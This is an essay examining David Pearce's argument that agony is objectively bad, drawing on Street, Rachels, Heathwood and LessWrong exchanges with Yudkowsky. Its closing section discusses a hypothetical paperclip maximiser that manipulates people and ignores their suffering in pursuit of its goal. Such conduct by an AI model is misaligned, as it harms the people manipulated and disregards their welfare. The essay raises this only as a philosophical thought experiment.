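# David Pearce's claim that pain is intrinsically and objectively bad

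## What does Pearce claim about pain?

David Pearce is a British philosopher who has spent three decades arguing for the abolition of suffering. In his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposed that humanity use biotechnology to remove unpleasant experience from all sentient life, including wild animals, and replace it with varying degrees of well-being. In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+.

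Pearce argues for the programme partly on practical grounds, since people already pursue happiness and do it badly. His moral argument rests on the claim that the badness of agony is part of how agony feels, and is therefore a fact about the world. In his view, people discover that pain is bad rather than make it bad by disapproving of it. He calls the badness "self-intimating", meaning that whoever is in agony cannot miss it. Most of the philosophy is in the manifesto's second chapter, *Why?*, on HedWeb, the website where Pearce keeps the book and his later writing.

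Pearce claims that pain is bad even when it serves no purpose, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about a fact. Cluster headaches, for example, cause attacks of severe pain around one eye that can last up to three hours and may return daily for weeks, even though nothing is wrong with the eye. The pain of a burn makes people pull their hand away, but the pain of a cluster headache doesn't warn of an injury or protect the body from one.

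### Bad in itself, and bad whatever anyone thinks

A cluster headache makes people lose sleep, miss work and dread the next one. Philosophers call it instrumentally bad because it has these bad effects. Something is intrinsically bad if it is bad in itself, apart from its effects. An attack that came on a free afternoon and left no damage or memory would have none of the effects above. If it would still be bad, then it is intrinsically bad.

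Many philosophers would agree that a headache is bad, but they disagree about what sort of truth this is. Moral realists think that some value judgements are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral anti-realists think that there are no such truths, and that value judgements express or depend on attitudes. An anti-realist can hate a headache as much as anyone and give money to cure it, but she doesn't think it is bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Pearce describes himself as a realist in *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode he recorded with Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering.

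Pearce thinks the badness of pain depends on minds, although readers often take "objectively bad" to mean the opposite. In a post on HedWeb (2026), he writes that nothing would matter in a world without valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience. In 1995 he argued that a valuable or disvaluable experience requires only the right pattern of firing in a brain, and that no state of the outside world is necessary or sufficient for it. A brain in a vat could therefore contain value, and by the same reasoning it could contain all the badness of a cluster headache.

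Pearce thinks value exists only where there is a mind, but he calls it objective because he takes minds to be part of the physical world. In the 1995 chapter on HedWeb, he argues that much of the confusion about this comes from conflating two senses of "subjective". A headache is subjective in that it exists only as somebody's experience, but whether a patient has one is not a matter of opinion. If she has one, a doctor who thinks she is faking is mistaken. Pearce thinks the same is true of the headache's badness, much as he does of the redness of a red experience.

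Pearce's claim requires the badness of pain to be stance-independent, meaning that it holds whatever anyone judges, wants or approves of. Rudeness is not stance-independent, since a gesture is rude only because people take it to be. On Pearce's account, a headache's badness can occur only in a mind but does not depend on that mind judging it bad. The philosopher Sharon Rawlette draws nearly the same distinction in her book *The Feeling of Value*. The blog post *Objectivity vs Subjectivity* (2025) reproduces a passage in which she separates mind-dependence from judgement-dependence and explains that she avoids the term "mind-independence" because it would be misleading for a realism based on how experiences feel. Tomasik pressed Pearce on this point in 2018, and Pearce readily agreed that value as he understands it depends on minds. Some of the dispute over whether he is "really" a realist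 is therefore about terminology.

Pearce's view can account for someone who sincerely judges her headache to be good because her sect teaches that pain is holy. In 1995 he treats value judgements as reports of a felt quality, and such reports can be false. He gives a similar reply to the nihilist who denies ever having felt this quality. The denial is no more evidence against the existence of value than people born unable to feel pain are evidence against the existence of pain.

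The sufferer's desires are harder to set aside than their judgments. Perhaps the awfulness of a headache is simply the sufferer's desperate wish for it to stop, in which case its badness depends on a stance after all. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, examines the parallel argument that if pleasure essentially involves the subject's wants and likings, its value would be subjective. Broi thinks the existing version of the argument can be resisted, but it still shows that Pearce has to assume that unpleasantness is a quality of the feeling and that the wish for relief is a response to it.

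### The wording, from 1995 to 2026

In 1995, Pearce called his position value-naturalism. He wrote that value is a natural property that certain brain states have and that future science could measure and manufacture. On HedWeb, he wrote that we live in a universe where "some things intrinsically matter and have positive or ...". He was much less certain at the end of the chapter, where he conceded that valuable experiences might turn out to be nothing more than "glorified tickles". He claimed only a prima facie case that maximising what people value amounts to maximising what is valuable.

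In the 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, Pearce put his claim in new words and with little of his earlier doubt. He said that, for reasons nobody understands, the "pleasure-pain axis discloses the world's inbuilt metric of value and disvalue". The axis is his name for the scale of hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels), which runs from agony through a neutral zero to bliss. When the host suggested that the disvalue of suffering might be analytically true, meaning true by definition, Pearce was reluctant to agree. He warned that people can smuggle too much into a definition, and that someone who hears voices might declare it analytically true that the voices are God's. His position therefore differs from the similar view in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that the unpleasant qualities of experience are bad by definition. Pearce thinks people discover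 that a headache is bad by having one.

William Joy interviewed Pearce in May 2025 for the thirtieth anniversary of his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. In the interview, which has the same title (Pearce and Joy 2025), Pearce repeats the metric formula almost word for word and adds that "(dis)value is an objective feature of reality itself". He also says that agony is disvaluable "for anyone, anywhere", whatever the sufferer's age, race or species. He notes that this runs counter to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He allows that creatures that evolved elsewhere might conceivably see our red as green, though he doubts even that, but he says they could not have evolved with pleasure and pain swapped.

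Pearce repeats the formula in his 2026 posts, though one of them replaces "world" with "universe." He also goes further, writing on HedWeb that only hedonic valence matters intrinsically. Elsewhere he shortens this to "No valence = no value."

Pearce's vocabulary looks steady over these thirty years, but his position has changed. In 1995 he treated felt value and pleasure as two different things that usually occur together. He listed experiences that are pleasant but not valued, and others that are ambivalent. Some utilitarians identify value with happiness, which he called "untenably simplistic" because there were too many plausible counter-examples. He defended the weaker claim that people find happiness valuable unless they have some reason not to. He also predicted that biotechnology would push the correlation between the states people find valuable and the states they find pleasant ever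 closer to 1. By 2018 he no longer treated value and pleasure as separate, and took the scale of pleasure and pain itself as the measure of value.

The word "metric" makes this a bigger change than Pearce's other wording does. A metric gives amounts, so if the pleasure-pain axis is the metric of value, a pleasant experience has value in proportion to its pleasantness, whether or not the person having it finds it worth anything. "Discloses" is a cautious verb, and "no valence, no value" strictly means only that nothing without hedonic tone has value, which leaves open that some pleasant states have none.

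The two versions lead to the same conclusion about the cluster headache but to different conclusions about mixed cases, such as the grief of a widower who would not want to be without it. On the 1995 account, his grief can be both painful and valuable. On the later account, it is bad in itself, and any good in it must lie in the pleasant feelings mixed with it or in its effects. The later account has the advantage of replacing "found valuable", which sounds rather like a stance, with "hurts", which does not. But it also exposes Pearce to the counter-examples that had put him off in 1995. When Joy asked how his predictions and aspirations had changed since the book, he talked about gene-editing and artificial intelligence and did not mention this change in his account.

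### If the scale has a positive half

Pearce is also a negative utilitarian, which means he thinks reducing suffering is the only moral aim, or at least the first. This is a view about what to do, whereas his claim about the headache is about what kind of fact its badness is. A person can hold either view without the other. Tomasik, for example, also gives suffering priority but grounds this in emotion, and a classical utilitarian, who weighs pleasure and pain equally, could accept all of Pearce's claim about the metric.

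Pearce's claim seems to fit classical utilitarianism better than negative utilitarianism, because it gives no obvious reason to count pain but not pleasure. In ecstatic epilepsy, a rare condition, seizures begin with a rush of bliss. If a cluster headache matters morally because its badness is part of the feeling, then this bliss should matter too, because its goodness is part of the feeling in the same way.

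Pearce answered in the 1995 chapter on HedWeb by distinguishing value from moral value. Bliss is valuable, he said, but value "in a distinctively moral sense" belongs only to actions that reduce suffering. He reasoned that nothing is inherently wrong with a world that contains no feeling, whereas something is terribly wrong with one that contains agony, and that no amount of happiness enjoyed by some can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. He accepted that his principle would require ending the world if that were possible and were the only way to end suffering. He also argued that the dispute between the two kinds of utilitarian hardly matters in practice, because a programme that makes everyone blissful satisfies both.

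The argument does show that missing bliss is not bad, since nobody suffers from the lack of bliss in an empty universe. But it does not show that bliss has no moral weight where it exists, or that it can never outweigh a mild pain. Pearce also does not keep his two kinds of value separate. Later in the same chapter, he says he will now examine moral value, then concludes that our ecstatic descendants' states of mind will be inherently more valuable than ours.

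By 2025 he had a different reply. He told Joy that negative utilitarians want to get rid of disappointment, boredom and even the faintest regret that life might have been better, so they should favour a future of superhuman bliss, since anything less might leave somebody wistful. He accepted Joy's description of him as a "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that he always puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness and uses happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. He would therefore always walk away from Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose joy depends on the torment of one child.

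This explains why a negative utilitarian might build a paradise, but not why happiness lacks weight of its own, because bliss matters in the argument only as a way to prevent regret. If engineers made people mildly content and incapable of disappointment, Pearce's 2025 argument would give no reason to make them any happier, except the tie-breaker. The tie-breaker implies that their extra happiness would be worth something, so Pearce still needs to explain why it should be worth so little compared with the slightest pain.

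One possible explanation is that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. Pearce shares this intuition, but in the interview with Pearce and Joy he warns against relying on it. He points out that starving rats will not cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate the reward system in their own brains. Even if pain can be more intense, that would only justify giving it more weight than pleasure, not ignoring pleasure entirely.

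Pearce has since come close to giving up his 1995 answer. In a 2026 post on HedWeb, he writes that pleasure has a normative aspect built in, just as despair does, and that if value can be naturalised at all, classical utilitarianism is the obvious and perhaps the only way to do it. He says his old restriction of "moral" value to the relief of suffering may have been "an empty verbalism". He still hesitates to adopt the symmetrical view because it would oblige him to accept a genie's offer of super-exponential growth in his own pleasure in exchange for exponential growth in someone else's suffering. He finds that obscene, though he admits that an appeal to moral intuition is a lame way to argue.

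The admission weakens his case, because the metric was supposed to make such appeals unnecessary. If experience of the pleasure-pain axis determines what matters, it should also determine whether to accept the genie's offer, and by Pearce's own account it seems to give the answer he rejects. The priority he gives to suffering therefore looks like a conviction he brings to the axis rather than one he derives from it, though his claim about the cluster headache doesn't depend on that priority.

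## How does Pearce argue that felt badness is an objective fact?

Pearce wrote his 1995 argument as a reply to an imagined scientist. The scientist accepts whatever physics finds, be it particles, fields or strings, and sees no place for value among them. He thinks people project their values onto the world, and that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Pearce answers him on HedWeb by comparing value with the colour red. His reasoning has five steps:

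1. Experienced redness exists only in minds.
2. Minds are brains at work, and brains are part of the physical world.
3. Experienced redness is therefore an objective feature of the physical world, and reports of it can be true or false.
4. Value and disvalue are qualities of experience, just as redness is.
5. Value and disvalue are therefore objective features of the physical world too, and reports of them can be true or false.

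Pearce uses "redness" to mean the way red looks, not the light that a tomato reflects. People see red in their dreams, and an electrode in the right part of the visual cortex can make someone see a red spot in a dark room. He concludes that the red belongs to a state of the brain. Most people mistakenly think it belongs to the tomato, but they are still seeing red. Pearce believes that people make the same mistake about value.

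Pearce imagines a scientist who objects that value is "subjective". He thinks the scientist is confusing two senses of the word, which can mean that something exists only as someone's experience or that it is a matter of opinion. The scientist notices that value exists only in minds and infers that there are no facts about it. Toothache also exists only as someone's experience, but nobody infers that there are no facts about toothache.

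This rebuts a bad argument against objective value but is not yet an argument for it. A critic can accept everything Pearce says about redness and still deny that badness is a quality of experience as redness is. The moral conclusion also needs further assumptions. Pearce wrote that his programme would be ethically mandatory if value judgements can be true or false and people can normally tell which they are.

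### Where value fits into physics

Pearce argues that felt badness can be part of the physical world even though physics describes charge, mass and spin but not badness. In his view, the equations of physics give only structure, meaning how quantities relate to one another and how they change. They don't specify the intrinsic nature of whatever has that structure, much as a circuit diagram shows how the parts connect but not what they are made of. On HedWeb he calls this intrinsic nature the "fire in the equations", a phrase he borrows from Stephen Hawking. He adds that each of us knows a little of it at first hand, because our own experience is part of the world that the equations describe. If seeing red is identical with a certain pattern of activity in the cortex, no equation has to change to accommodate it. He thinks the same is true of felt value.

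The philosopher Stuart Rachels makes a related point in *Hedonic Value* (1998). He grants that physicalists will have trouble explaining why certain physical processes are bad, but they already have trouble explaining why those processes feel awful, and the two problems are the same if the badness lies in the awful feeling.

Pearce later built a bolder conjecture on this point in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*. He proposed that experience is the intrinsic nature of everything physical, not just of brains. He also proposed that quantum superpositions of neurons, each lasting less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), unify minds, and he described an experiment on cultured neurons that could detect these superpositions.

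The claim about pain does not depend on any of this. It requires experiences to be real and, if their badness is to be a physical fact, to be physical. A conventional materialist, who thinks matter had no experiential side until nervous systems evolved, can accept both. Even a dualist, who denies that experiences are physical, can treat them as facts about the world. Pearce told Joy in their interview that his programme for abolishing suffering would survive if he were wrong about consciousness. In a post on HedWeb (2026), he calls the conjecture just his "working assumption". The value claim is, however, incompatible with illusionism, the view that experiences do not really have the felt qualities they seem to have.

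### Does evolution explain the badness away?

The imagined scientist also explains why people would believe in objective value even if there were none. Taboos against incest arose independently in many cultures, and natural selection can explain this whether or not incest is wrong. Philosophers call this kind of argument evolutionary debunking.

Sharon Street makes an evolutionary argument about pain in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). An animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants, so evolution would have led us to think such sensations bad whether or not they were. Street argues that we can explain this belief by its usefulness to our ancestors, without assuming that it is true.

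Pearce had already replied that selection explains why organisms kept a state, not why the state feels as it does. Colour vision spread because it helped animals recognise things that mattered to their survival, but that doesn't explain why red looks the way it does. He writes on HedWeb that if telepathy had existed, evolutionary psychologists would have had excellent models of why telepaths outbred everyone else, but telepathy itself would still have been a mystery. In 2026 he still writes that evolution "stumbled on" the pleasure-pain axis.

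Pearce's reply works if "this is bad" only reports a felt quality. Evolution gave us colour vision, and nobody thinks this discredits the report that something looks red. But Street attacks the belief that pain gives the sufferer a reason to stop it, and Pearce's reply protects that belief only if the reason is part of the feeling.

The comparison with redness is also imperfect. If everyone's experiences of red and green had been swapped from birth, they would still pick the same fruit. Pearce doesn't think pleasure and pain could be swapped without affecting behaviour. In 1995 he doubted whether it made sense to imagine someone with an inverted pleasure-pain spectrum who knowingly pursued the outcome she least desired. For him, then, the awfulness of pain is closely tied to the drive to escape it.

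Street uses this tie in what she calls the Pain Dilemma. If aversion is not part of what makes a sensation a pain, a patient with a broken leg could take a drug that made him enjoy the same sensation, and it is hard to believe that the sensation would still give him a reason to stop it. If aversion is part of pain, then pain is bad at least partly because the sufferer takes it to be bad, so its badness depends on an attitude. Street counts even a wordless urge to get away as an attitude, which lets her include animals. She also cites patients who report that, after certain drugs or operations, they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it.

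Pearce could agree that the drugged patient has nothing to complain of, because he calls the unpleasantness bad, not the throbbing that usually comes with it. But he would have to deny that unpleasantness is an attitude towards a sensation. Rachels defends this denial at length, arguing that unpleasantness is intrinsic to an experience and does not consist in a signal of bodily damage, an urge to end the experience or a dislike of it. Street's Pain Dilemma fails if Rachels is right, but succeeds if unpleasantness is a kind of dislike.

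The philosopher Leonard Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience* (2008), offers a more careful version of Pearce's reply. Debunkers often say that people project their feelings onto things, as when someone feels disgust and concludes that a harmless practice is wrong. Katz asks how someone could make this error in judging her own suffering to be bad, since she isn't projecting the feeling onto anything else. He also questions the claim that a world without value is simpler. If the brain state, the suffering and its badness are one thing described in three ways, then badness adds nothing to the world the debunker already accepts.

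That second point, that badness is nothing extra to posit, holds only if badness is identical with suffering, which the debunker denies. Katz admits that he may only be replacing one evolutionary "just-so story" with another.

Ben Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, reverses the order of events in Street's account. He reads Street as saying that injury already hurt, and that evolution favoured the animals that hated the pain. Bramble suggests that animals hated pain from the beginning, and that injury came to hurt because animals that happened to feel pain when injured were better at avoiding injury. Evolution would then have made use of the hatred without creating it, and Bramble proposes that animals hated pain because it is bad.

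He concedes that our hatred of pain may have evolved together with pain's link to injury, in which case the debunking argument would succeed. He doubts this because any feeling could have served as the one to hate, whereas pain seems to deserve hatred. But we might expect animals that evolved to avoid a feeling to think it deserves hatred. Bramble answers that people want many things not to happen without finding them aversive in the way pain is. This is a good reason to think that unpleasantness is a distinctive quality, but a weaker one for thinking that it merits hatred.

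### Three objections and a world of sleepwalkers

Pearce raises four objections to his own view. First, when people call a war evil, they are talking about the war, not their own experience. Second, people's values conflict, and contradictory judgements cannot both be true. Third, Hitler sincerely found persecuting Jews valuable, so Pearce's view seems to imply that it was valuable. Fourth, valuing something doesn't make it valuable.

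Pearce answers all but the last with a story based on a real sleep disorder, in which people act out their dreams because their muscles don't go limp as they normally would. He imagines a world where everyone has the disorder and nobody ever wakes. At first the dreams match the sleepers' surroundings only by chance. Natural selection favours the sleepers whose dreams match best, and they evolve sense organs through which the surroundings steer their dreams. After millions of years the sleeping bodies have built skyscrapers and jumbo jets, although each sleeper has only ever perceived his own dream.

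Pearce thinks waking life is much like this, and that what we call perception is a simulation run by the brain and partly controlled by the senses. On HedWeb in 2026, he said he was "highly confident" of this. He points out that someone can believe it without believing that the world outside the simulation consists of experience.

On this account, a woman who calls a war evil refers directly only to the war in her own simulation, so she is unknowingly describing her own experience. But people who watch a football match on television are talking about the match, even though they see only a screen. If nobody can refer to anything beyond their own simulation, then Pearce's statements about brains and evolution are only about his simulation too. He acknowledges on HedWeb that his account may lead to paradoxes of self-reference. His claim about pain doesn't need this account, though, because someone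 who says that her headache is bad is talking about her own experience on any theory of perception.

He deals with conflicting values in the same way. Two judgements contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, and judgements about separate dreams are not. Sincere opponents therefore no longer disagree. A slaveholder who approves of slavery and an abolitionist who condemns it would each be describing his own inner world correctly. Pearce accepts that some readers may be uncomfortable with this consequence. It is a particular problem for him because he also says that agony is bad for anyone, anywhere, which can be true only if at least one value judgement is about other people's experience.

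Pearce argues that Hitler really did experience something evil, but that it belonged to phantoms in his own mind's simulation of the world. Hitler attributed the evil to the real Jews outside the simulation and tried to destroy them. Pearce calls this an "epistemic rather than evaluative failure" because Hitler was right that he faced something horrible but wrong about where it was. Pearce acknowledges that the argument is false if Hitler directly perceived his victims. The argument also makes Hitler resemble a man who kills his wife in his sleep, and it barely addresses the value Hitler found in the persecution itself.

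Pearce could have replied more simply that if the victims' agony was bad because of how it felt, the persecution was appalling whatever Hitler felt about it. This reply needs no theory of perception, and it follows easily from Pearce's later view, which measures value by pleasure and pain rather than by what people find valuable. But that view also implies that Hitler's satisfaction had some value, however small compared with the suffering, and many critics of hedonism would reject that.

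### Valued and valuable

The last objection, which doesn't depend on how perception works, is that people can apparently value things that are not valuable, just as they desire things that are not desirable. Suppose Pearce is right that value judgements truly report a distinctive kind of experience. His critic compares such experiences to tickles. A tickle is real and makes you want to do something about it, but it doesn't follow that you ought to.

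Pearce replies to a critic on HedWeb that the universe contains literally valuable experiences just as it contains literally painful ones. He says nobody could sensibly ask whether an experience found really painful was really painful, although the critic may ask whether an experience found really valuable is really valuable or only seems so. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, he said it was "not an open question" whether agony is disvaluable to the victim. The wording recalls the philosopher G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that whatever natural property a thing has, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good.

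Nobody asks whether a painful experience is really painful, because "painful" describes how the experience feels. A patient can be wrong about what is causing her pain, but not about whether it hurts. "Bad" could also simply describe how an experience feels, in which case agony would certainly be bad. A nihilist could agree, since he accepts that agony feels dreadful but denies that this gives anyone a reason to prevent it. Pearce needs "bad" to include that reason, because otherwise nobody would be obliged to support his programme.

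If "bad" implies a reason to act, something might feel bad without being bad. For example, a visitor on the glass floor of a tower may really feel that she is in danger and has to step back, even though the floor is perfectly safe.

Pearce could answer that her fear is mistaken about something outside itself, whether the floor will hold. Agony isn't about anything outside itself, so no outside fact could show it to be mistaken. This is close to what Katz says about projection, and it explains why realists would rather argue from pain than from incest taboos. But the nihilist's objection is that there are no facts about what anyone has reason to do, and the fact that agony isn't about anything outside itself doesn't prove that there are.

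Other philosophers deny that the evaluation is part of the feeling. Rachels quotes Norton Nelkin, who held that pains are bad but that "no phenomenal state in and of itself wears that evaluation." Nelkin thought that a pain consists of a sensation and a spontaneous appraisal of it as a sign of harm to the body. Rachels asks how infants and cats could feel pain if they lack the concept of bodily harm. Street's account avoids this problem because it relies on a wordless urge to get away, which requires no concepts.

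Even some realists claim less than Pearce does. In another passage that Rachels quotes, Thomas Nagel writes that a severe headache seems to him bad, not merely unpleasant, and that it is "barely conceivable" that this is an illusion. He therefore leaves slight room for doubt about whether the headache is bad, which nobody would do about whether it hurts. Rachels himself claims only that severe pain gives the sufferer evidence that it is bad in some way. Other people lack this evidence because they can't feel the pain, and it has to outweigh the evidence for nihilism, which includes the success of a physics that makes no use of value. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that Nagel is merely expressing confidence in passages like this one. Rachels answers that the confidence is appropriate.

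Pearce's comparison with pain supports something like Rachels's conclusion. People in agony can hardly be wrong about how bad it feels, and they find it very hard to doubt that it is bad. But the comparison doesn't show that judging how bad agony feels is the same as judging that it is bad. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Pearce called the state he had in mind a "hybrid" of the descriptive and the evaluative, and admitted that it was very mysterious.

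He had left the question open in 1995 too. When critics say that valuable experiences are really just vibrations of superstrings, he replies on HedWeb that some vibrations of superstrings must then really be valuable experiences. He admits that this isn't very illuminating. He then concedes that valuable experiences may be only "glorified tickles", and that "we simply don't know". If they are, felt value could be as real and physical as redness, and people could report it accurately, without it giving anyone a reason to act.

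## Must anyone who understands another's agony count it as bad?

Pearce wants people to abolish suffering in strangers and in fish, so he needs agony to be bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it. Even if Pearce is right that a cluster headache gives the woman who has it a reason to stop it, it may not give a stranger one. Losing a chess game is bad for the loser, but the winner had a reason to bring it about. An egoist could take a similar view of agony and hold that people have reason to avoid their own but no reason to care about anyone else's.

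Pearce's phrase "for anyone, anywhere" could mean that agony is bad for whoever has it, which an egoist accepts, or that it is bad from everyone's point of view, which an egoist denies. Pearce moves from the first reading to the second with a claim about knowledge. In the 2025 Pearce and Joy interview, he blames "highly genetically adaptive epistemological limitations" for most people's failure to see that agony is bad wherever it occurs. People feel only their own experiences, so each seems, to themselves, to be the centre of the world. He says natural selection favoured this illusion, along with a readiness to die for two brothers or eight cousins but not for a distant country. On his view, the scientific picture of the world has no such centre, and a stranger's pain is as real as one's own. Pearce concludes that someone who knew every fact, including how each experience feels from the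 inside, could no more disregard another person's agony than her own.

### Jane's hamburger

Pearce defended this argument at length on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. *Decision Theory FAQ* (Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013), a guide to the theory of rational choice, uses the example of Jane, a diner at a new restaurant who doesn't know if the chef is any good. The monkfish will be either good or terrible, the hamburger will be edible either way, and she will go hungry without a main course. The hamburger is therefore better than no main course, whatever the chef is like. The table of outcomes leaves out the cow used to make the hamburger.

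Pearce, who is vegan, commented that Jane was irrational because she had discounted the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He argued that an ideally rational agent would weigh all points of view impartially. He later explained that weighing them impartially didn't mean weighing them equally, since a cow's preferences outweigh those of a less sentient mosquito. But in his view, nobody may discount a stronger preference because it belongs to another species or because they imagine a weaker one more vividly.

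The commenter Larks replied that on LessWrong "rationality" meant getting what you want and believing what is true, and that neither determines what you should want. Yudkowsky agreed, arguing that Jane could understand the cow perfectly and still choose the plan that got her the most hamburgers. "Jane doesn't have any false epistemic beliefs about being special," he wrote. Pearce answered that Jane "does not accurately model the world", because an accurate model would include every first-person perspective and give each its due weight. He conceded that most people would say Jane lacked altruism, not reason, but asked why anyone should base a standard of rationality on an evolved delusion.

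Yudkowsky is right that preferring one's own dinner isn't a belief about the universe, just as football fans can want their team to win without thinking it has a special place in physics. Pearce made a stronger case when he asked whether someone who steals from his own pension fund is wicked or irrational. Most people would say irrational, because his poverty in old age will be as real as his wants today. Pearce thinks the same reasoning applies to other people's suffering. The commenter khafra replied that it makes sense to treat a whole person as one agent because people can make enforceable contracts, and those who do so outcompete those who don't. That explains why the practice is useful, but not why the thief should care about his old age if he doesn't. On Yudkowsky's definition, a thief who truly doesn't care makes no mistake, which many people would find hard to accept.

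Another commenter, notsonewuser, wrote that he had burned ants to death with a magnifying glass. He said that he knew they were suffering, that he enjoyed it partly for that reason, and that no fact about ants would change his mind. Pearce replied that notsonewuser hadn't adequately represented what the ants were going through. He compared him to a masochist who is aroused by a video of someone being hurt against their will. Pearce argued that opioids released in the masochist's brain make the scene feel pleasant and hide from him how it feels to the victim. He added that an electrode in the right part of the cortex can make everything seem funny, even your own child drowning, without making the drowning funny.

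This reply works better for the masochist than for the man with the magnifying glass. The masochist may imagine that the victim's experience is like his own excitement. But notsonewuser enjoyed burning the ants because they were suffering, so his pleasure depended on recognizing that they were. He enjoyed causing panic, which doesn't require thinking that panic is enjoyable to feel. Pearce has to add that nobody who grasped the panic from the inside could enjoy causing it. Pearce admitted that he probably couldn't change the man's mind without rewiring his brain, but said the same of people who refuse to learn quantum physics.

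### Is pain bad because it is unwanted?

On LessWrong, Pearce mostly talked about preferences. He told Yudkowsky that nobody needs moral realism to see that privileging a weak preference over a strong one is irrational. But on Pearce's own theory, the cow's preference matters because of what she would feel. Preference-based views instead hold that pain is bad because whoever has it wants it to stop.

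Chris Heathwood's *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (2007) gives a detailed account of pleasure and pain that supports such a view. A massage, warm sunshine and the smell of fresh bread are all pleasant, but Heathwood can find no single feeling that they share. He thinks they are pleasant because the person having each sensation wants to be having it. Similarly, he thinks a sensation is unpleasant at a given moment if and only if the person having it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, that very sensation not to be occurring.

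Each part of the definition deals with a problem case. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol wants to feel the sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working, so the sting can still be unpleasant. A man who loved a sugary cereal as a child may crave the taste again and then find it sickly. He wanted a taste of that kind, but he doesn't want the particular taste he is now having. Heathwood defines unpleasantness rather than pain because itching and nausea can be dreadful without strictly being painful. He imagines a torturer who uses only itchy jumpers, rotten food and near-suffocation. Nobody would excuse her on the grounds that she had caused no pain.

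Heathwood's theory explains why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites, which Pearce takes for granted. If they are just two felt qualities, it is unclear why they should be opposites or lie on a single scale with a zero in the middle. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo feel different, but they aren't opposites. Heathwood holds that pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites because wanting something and wanting it not to happen are opposites, while Pearce can only say that this is how the feelings are.

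But people seem to want unpleasant sensations to end because they are unpleasant. Rachels objected that, on Heathwood's theory, this would mean that people want the sensations to end because they want them to end. Heathwood replies that the explanation makes sense for future sensations. A patient can dread the dentist's drill because she expects to want it to stop. For a sensation she is having now, he accepts that it is unpleasant because she wants it to stop, not the reverse. He admits that this is less intuitive, but finds it acceptable in a theory that explains what pleasures have in common. His examples of a massage and a peach make this seem a minor drawback, but it is much harder to believe that a cluster headache is agony because the patient wants it to stop.

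Pearce and Heathwood can agree about a pain nobody minds, such as the throbbing of Street's drugged patient, since neither would call it unpleasant. They would disagree about someone who feels awful but doesn't want the feeling to stop, such as a patient too depressed to want anything. Pearce could still call her state bad. Heathwood would have to say either that the feeling isn't unpleasant or that she does have a desire about it. He could plausibly say the second, because by "desire" he means only being for or against something, which takes no energy.

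Heathwood's and Pearce's verdicts on the masochist are also close. Heathwood loves vindaloo and his mother finds it painful, but she would be wrong to conclude that it is unpleasant for him. On Heathwood's theory, a sting is pleasant for a masochist who wants it for its own sake. If he wants it only as a means to arousal, it may be as unpleasant as alcohol on a wound. Pearce would ask how the sting feels to the masochist, and would probably reach the same verdicts. Heathwood can also agree that the masochist watching the video is mistaken if he thinks the victim's experience is pleasant, since the victim desperately wants it to stop.

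If Heathwood is right, the badness of agony depends on the sufferer's attitude, so it isn't stance-independent. This weakens Pearce's argument from knowledge. If agony is bad because the sufferer wants it to stop, a bystander can know what makes it bad without wanting the same thing, just as a chess player can know what her opponent wants without wanting it herself. Heathwood's view leaves open whether other people have a reason to prevent agony. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible could still object to Jane's hamburger as strongly as Pearce does.

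### The agent that wants only paperclips

On LessWrong, Yudkowsky gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, an agent that predicts what each of its possible actions would lead to and always chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. If it has to manipulate people, it will work out everything about their minds that affects their behaviour, including why they find agony unbearable and why philosophers write papers about it. This knowledge does not change its goal, because somebody's agony is not "a future paperclip".

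Pearce accepted that an unconscious machine could behave like this, since it wouldn't understand what it was doing. But if it discovered what agony feels like, he argued, it would have learned something momentous about the world and could hardly leave its goals unchanged. In his view, anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". He doubted that two agents who knew all the same facts, including how every experience feels, could still disagree. He compared such a disagreement to a fist fight between two mirror-touch synaesthetes, people who feel on their own bodies the touches they see others receive. But he admitted that he didn't know what a superintelligence would do.

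One commenter retorted that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their appeal. Yudkowsky developed the point by treating knowledge as the ability to narrow down how the world might be and so predict what will happen. In this sense, the paperclip maximiser can know all about suffering without feeling any. If Pearce insists that knowing a state of mind requires having it yourself, in a way that moves you, then he doesn't know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, because knowing that would move him to make paperclips.

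Pearce could partly answer this by saying that full access to such an agent's mind would reveal that its anguish is bad, not that paperclips are good. He had already said that if a shortage of paperclips caused the agent superhuman anguish, that anguish would take priority over mere human despair. But if full access means going through another mind's experiences, anyone who has it should acquire the craving for paperclips along with the anguish. If it means only knowing about those experiences, an agent could know about the anguish and not care.

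Pearce could reply that someone who went through both the ants' panic and their tormentor's enjoyment would find the panic worse and choose to prevent it. That seems plausible, but she would be choosing between her own experiences, and even an egoist thinks people have reason to prevent their own panic. Her choice doesn't show that the man with the magnifying glass, who will never feel the ants' panic, has a reason to stop.

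The commenter Kawoomba suggested that the paperclip maximiser might suffer after all, because a detailed enough model of a suffering person would itself suffer. Another commenter replied that this would make no difference unless the suffering part controlled what the agent did. A thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it doesn't swerve to avoid someone's head. Yudkowsky told Pearce that his argument needed "some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind", however that mind is built.

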